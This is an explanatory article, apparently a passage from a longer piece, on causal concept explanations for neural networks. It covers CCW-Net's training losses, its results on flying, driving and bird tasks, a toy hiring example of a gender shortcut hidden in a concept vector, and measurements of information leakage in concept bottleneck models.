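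In the grader with headings, the score is 3C + M + H, and length adds two examples and three headings. The direct effect of length is 3, the effect through examples is 2, and the effect through headings is 3, for a total of 8. Two of the three headings exist because of the examples, but their points count towards the effect through headings. This follows the rule described in *Adaptive Bootstrap Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses in the Mediation Pathway Analysis* (2023), where the effect through a mediator combines every route into that mediator with that mediator's direct effect on the outcome.

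The remainder matters when the concept changes how mediators occur together. Suppose a grader gives 4 points to an answer that has both an example and a heading, and nothing otherwise:

| | Have an example | Have a heading | Have both | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 50% | 50% | 25% | 1 |
| Long answers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2 |

Length raises the average score by 1 without making either feature more common. The direct effect and both indirect effects are zero, so the whole total effect is in the remainder. *Non-linear Mediation Analysis with High-dimensional Mediators whose Causal Structure is Unknown* (2020) notes that the remainder cannot be attributed to any single mediator. According to *Childhood adversity and gestational diabetes*, which applies the method to body mass index and depression, the remainder is generally zero if the mediators are independent given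 the exposure and confounders.

### CCW-Net and its training losses

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, by Rountree, Verma and colleagues, builds these effects into training. Their network, CCW-Net, starts from an existing model with frozen weights. An encoder turns that model's last internal layer into one vector per concept, and a new output layer predicts from these vectors alone. The length of a vector, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the concept is present. Its direction can express how the concept appears in this case, such as how sharp a left turn is.

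Besides learning the task and the concept labels, the network trains on four further losses:

- *Necessity*: if a concept is absent, replacing its vector with one from a case where it is present should not change the output.
- *Sufficiency*: the separate contributions of the present concepts should add up to the correct output.
- *Independence*: the contributions of all the concepts, each measured with the others set to zero, should add up to their joint effect.
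- *Presence*: each present concept should contribute at least an equal share, so that one does not do all the work.

The replacement vectors for the necessity loss come from a separate generative model that learns what each concept's vector looks like when the concept is present or absent.

Necessity and independence conflict. Suppose "climb" alone raises an aircraft's pitch command by 2 and "dive" alone lowers it by 2. If we insert an active "dive" vector during a climb, adding the two effects gives 0, but the necessity loss requires the command to stay at 2. The network can satisfy both losses only because independence applies to combinations that occur in training, and climbing and diving never occur together. The concepts' contributions therefore need not add up when concepts are combined in unusual ways.

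### Results on flying, driving and birds

Rountree and colleagues tested CCW-Net on three tasks. In the first, one aircraft follows another, with lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive as the concepts. In the second, a car drives round a track, with left, right and straight as the concepts. The third task is to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as a yellow belly.

The baseline for flying and driving is CW-Net, an earlier design that represents each concept as a single number. The baseline for birds is a *concept bottleneck model* (CBM), which predicts the labelled concepts and then uses those predictions to produce its answer. The main measure is the share of the concepts' effect on the output that comes from concepts labelled as present.

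| Task | Model | Share from present concepts | Task error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying | CCW-Net | 94.5% | 0.125 |
| Flying | CCW-Net without the four losses | 88.1% | 0.124 |
| Flying | CW-Net | 50.0% | 0.122 |
| Driving | CCW-Net | 89.8% | 0.0419 |
| Driving | CCW-Net without the four losses | 87.5% | 0.0419 |
| Driving | CW-Net | 33.1% | 0.0015 |
| Birds | CCW-Net without the four losses | 91.3% | – |
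| Birds | CBM | 41.6% | – |

Most of the improvement comes from the architecture. The four losses add about 6 points for flying and 2 for driving, and the 95% intervals overlap in both cases. CW-Net's shares for flying and driving are what an even spread of the effect over the concepts would give. For birds, an average image has 7 of the 112 attributes, so an even spread would give only about 6%. The CBM's share is higher, so it does favour present concepts.

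The bird test also suits CCW-Net's design. The researchers set each concept to absent in turn and recorded how much the output changed. In CCW-Net, an absent concept already has a vector close to zero, so setting it to zero changes very little.

CCW-Net's driving result came with an error 28 times CW-Net's, although both models could drive the track. Giving each concept a vector of 16 numbers instead of one number reduced CCW-Net's error to 0.0031, but it also lowered the share from present concepts to 71.9%.

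To get the flying figures, the researchers matched similar moments of flight whose labels differed by one swap, such as climb for dive. They then exchanged the vectors one at a time and measured how much the output changed. Each concept's figure comes from comparisons in which its own label stayed the same. For example, the figure for lead pursuit is how much exchanging its vector changes the controls when the aircraft goes from climbing to diving while remaining in lead pursuit. If the vector carried only its label, exchanging it would not change the controls. The 94.5% therefore shows that present concepts carry most of this change, but the change comes from information beyond the labels.

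### A shortcut inside a legitimate concept

The direct effect in CCW-Net is zero by construction, but only relative to the concept vectors. Rountree and colleagues make claims only about how the vectors affect the output inside CCW-Net, not about how the input does. A vector can still carry shortcut information to the output.

Suppose a hiring model has one concept, "experienced", with a vector of two numbers, a and b, and gives a score of 10a + 6b.

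| Candidate | Label | Vector | Length of vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced man | Present | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.86 | 10 |
| Experienced woman | Present | (0.7, −0.5) | 0.86 | 4 |

The two candidates are equally experienced, and the vectors have the same length, so the model correctly labels both as experienced. But the second number encodes gender and lowers the woman's score by 6 points. The direct effect of gender is 0 relative to the vector and −6 relative to the label.

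The four losses would not prevent this shortcut. Necessity applies only to absent concepts, and independence and presence hold automatically because there is only one concept. Sufficiency could even encourage the shortcut, because if the decisions the model learns to imitate favour men, the "experienced" vector must encode gender to reproduce them.

Detecting the shortcut requires changing it while the legitimate concept stays fixed:

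1. Make pairs of applications that differ only in gender, and check that people would judge the experience in both to be the same.
2. Run the model on both and record every concept vector.
3. Insert the "experienced" vector from one run into the other, leaving the remaining vectors alone.
4. Repeat this for each vector separately and for all of them together, since the shortcut may be spread over several.

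In the example, the third step changes the score by 6, but the score should stay the same. The pairs must match on more than the yes-or-no label, because a vector may legitimately encode whether someone has two years of experience or twenty. Another test replaces each vector with the average vector for its label. With equal numbers of men and women, the average is (0.7, 0), and both candidates score 7. If accuracy also falls sharply, the vectors contained other information needed for the task.

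Training a classifier to predict gender from the vector is easier, but it does not show that the output layer uses the information.

### Evidence of leakage

Researchers call this problem *information leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In *task leakage*, a concept's representation contains more information about the correct answer than the concept itself does. In *inter-concept leakage*, the representation contains information about other concepts.

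The ablations of CCW-Net provide indirect evidence. When the model represented each concept with a single number, its error on the flying task was 0.412. When it used a vector of 16 numbers instead, the error fell to 0.123, although the concept labels were almost equally accurate in both versions. The vectors must therefore have supplied useful information that the labels lacked. That information need not be a shortcut, because four yes-or-no labels are not enough to fly an aircraft precisely.

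In a second ablation, the flying task included a placebo concept, which should have had no effect. Without the four losses, the placebo's vector carried 98.2% of the measured effect, and the real concepts that were present carried 0.9%. With the losses, the placebo's share fell to 28.2%.

Standard checks did not detect the problem. The accuracy of the real concepts stayed almost the same, and a common measure of whether each part of a representation corresponds to a single concept was 0.999 out of 1 in both versions. Label noise of 10% caused a similar problem, reducing the share from present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6% while barely changing concept accuracy.

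*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both forms of leakage in four kinds of concept model. A leakage of zero means the predicted concepts carry no more information than the true ones.

| Model | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| CEM (concepts as vectors) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

These figures come from one training run per model. CEM leaks almost twice as much as the ordinary CBM, which fits the argument in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer representations tend to increase leakage. ECBM's near-zero leakage scores are misleading because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so information can bypass them.

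Task leakage can also miss a shortcut that the model uses. If the test data are balanced so that gender does not help predict the correct answer, a vector that encodes gender contains no extra information about that answer. The hiring model above would then have a task leakage of zero, even though it scores the woman 6 points lower.

One remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before making the prediction, as "hard" concept bottleneck models do. This would remove the second number from the "experienced" vector, along with the gender information it carries. But if the concept predictor labels men experienced more often than equally qualified women, gender will still affect the score through the rounded label.
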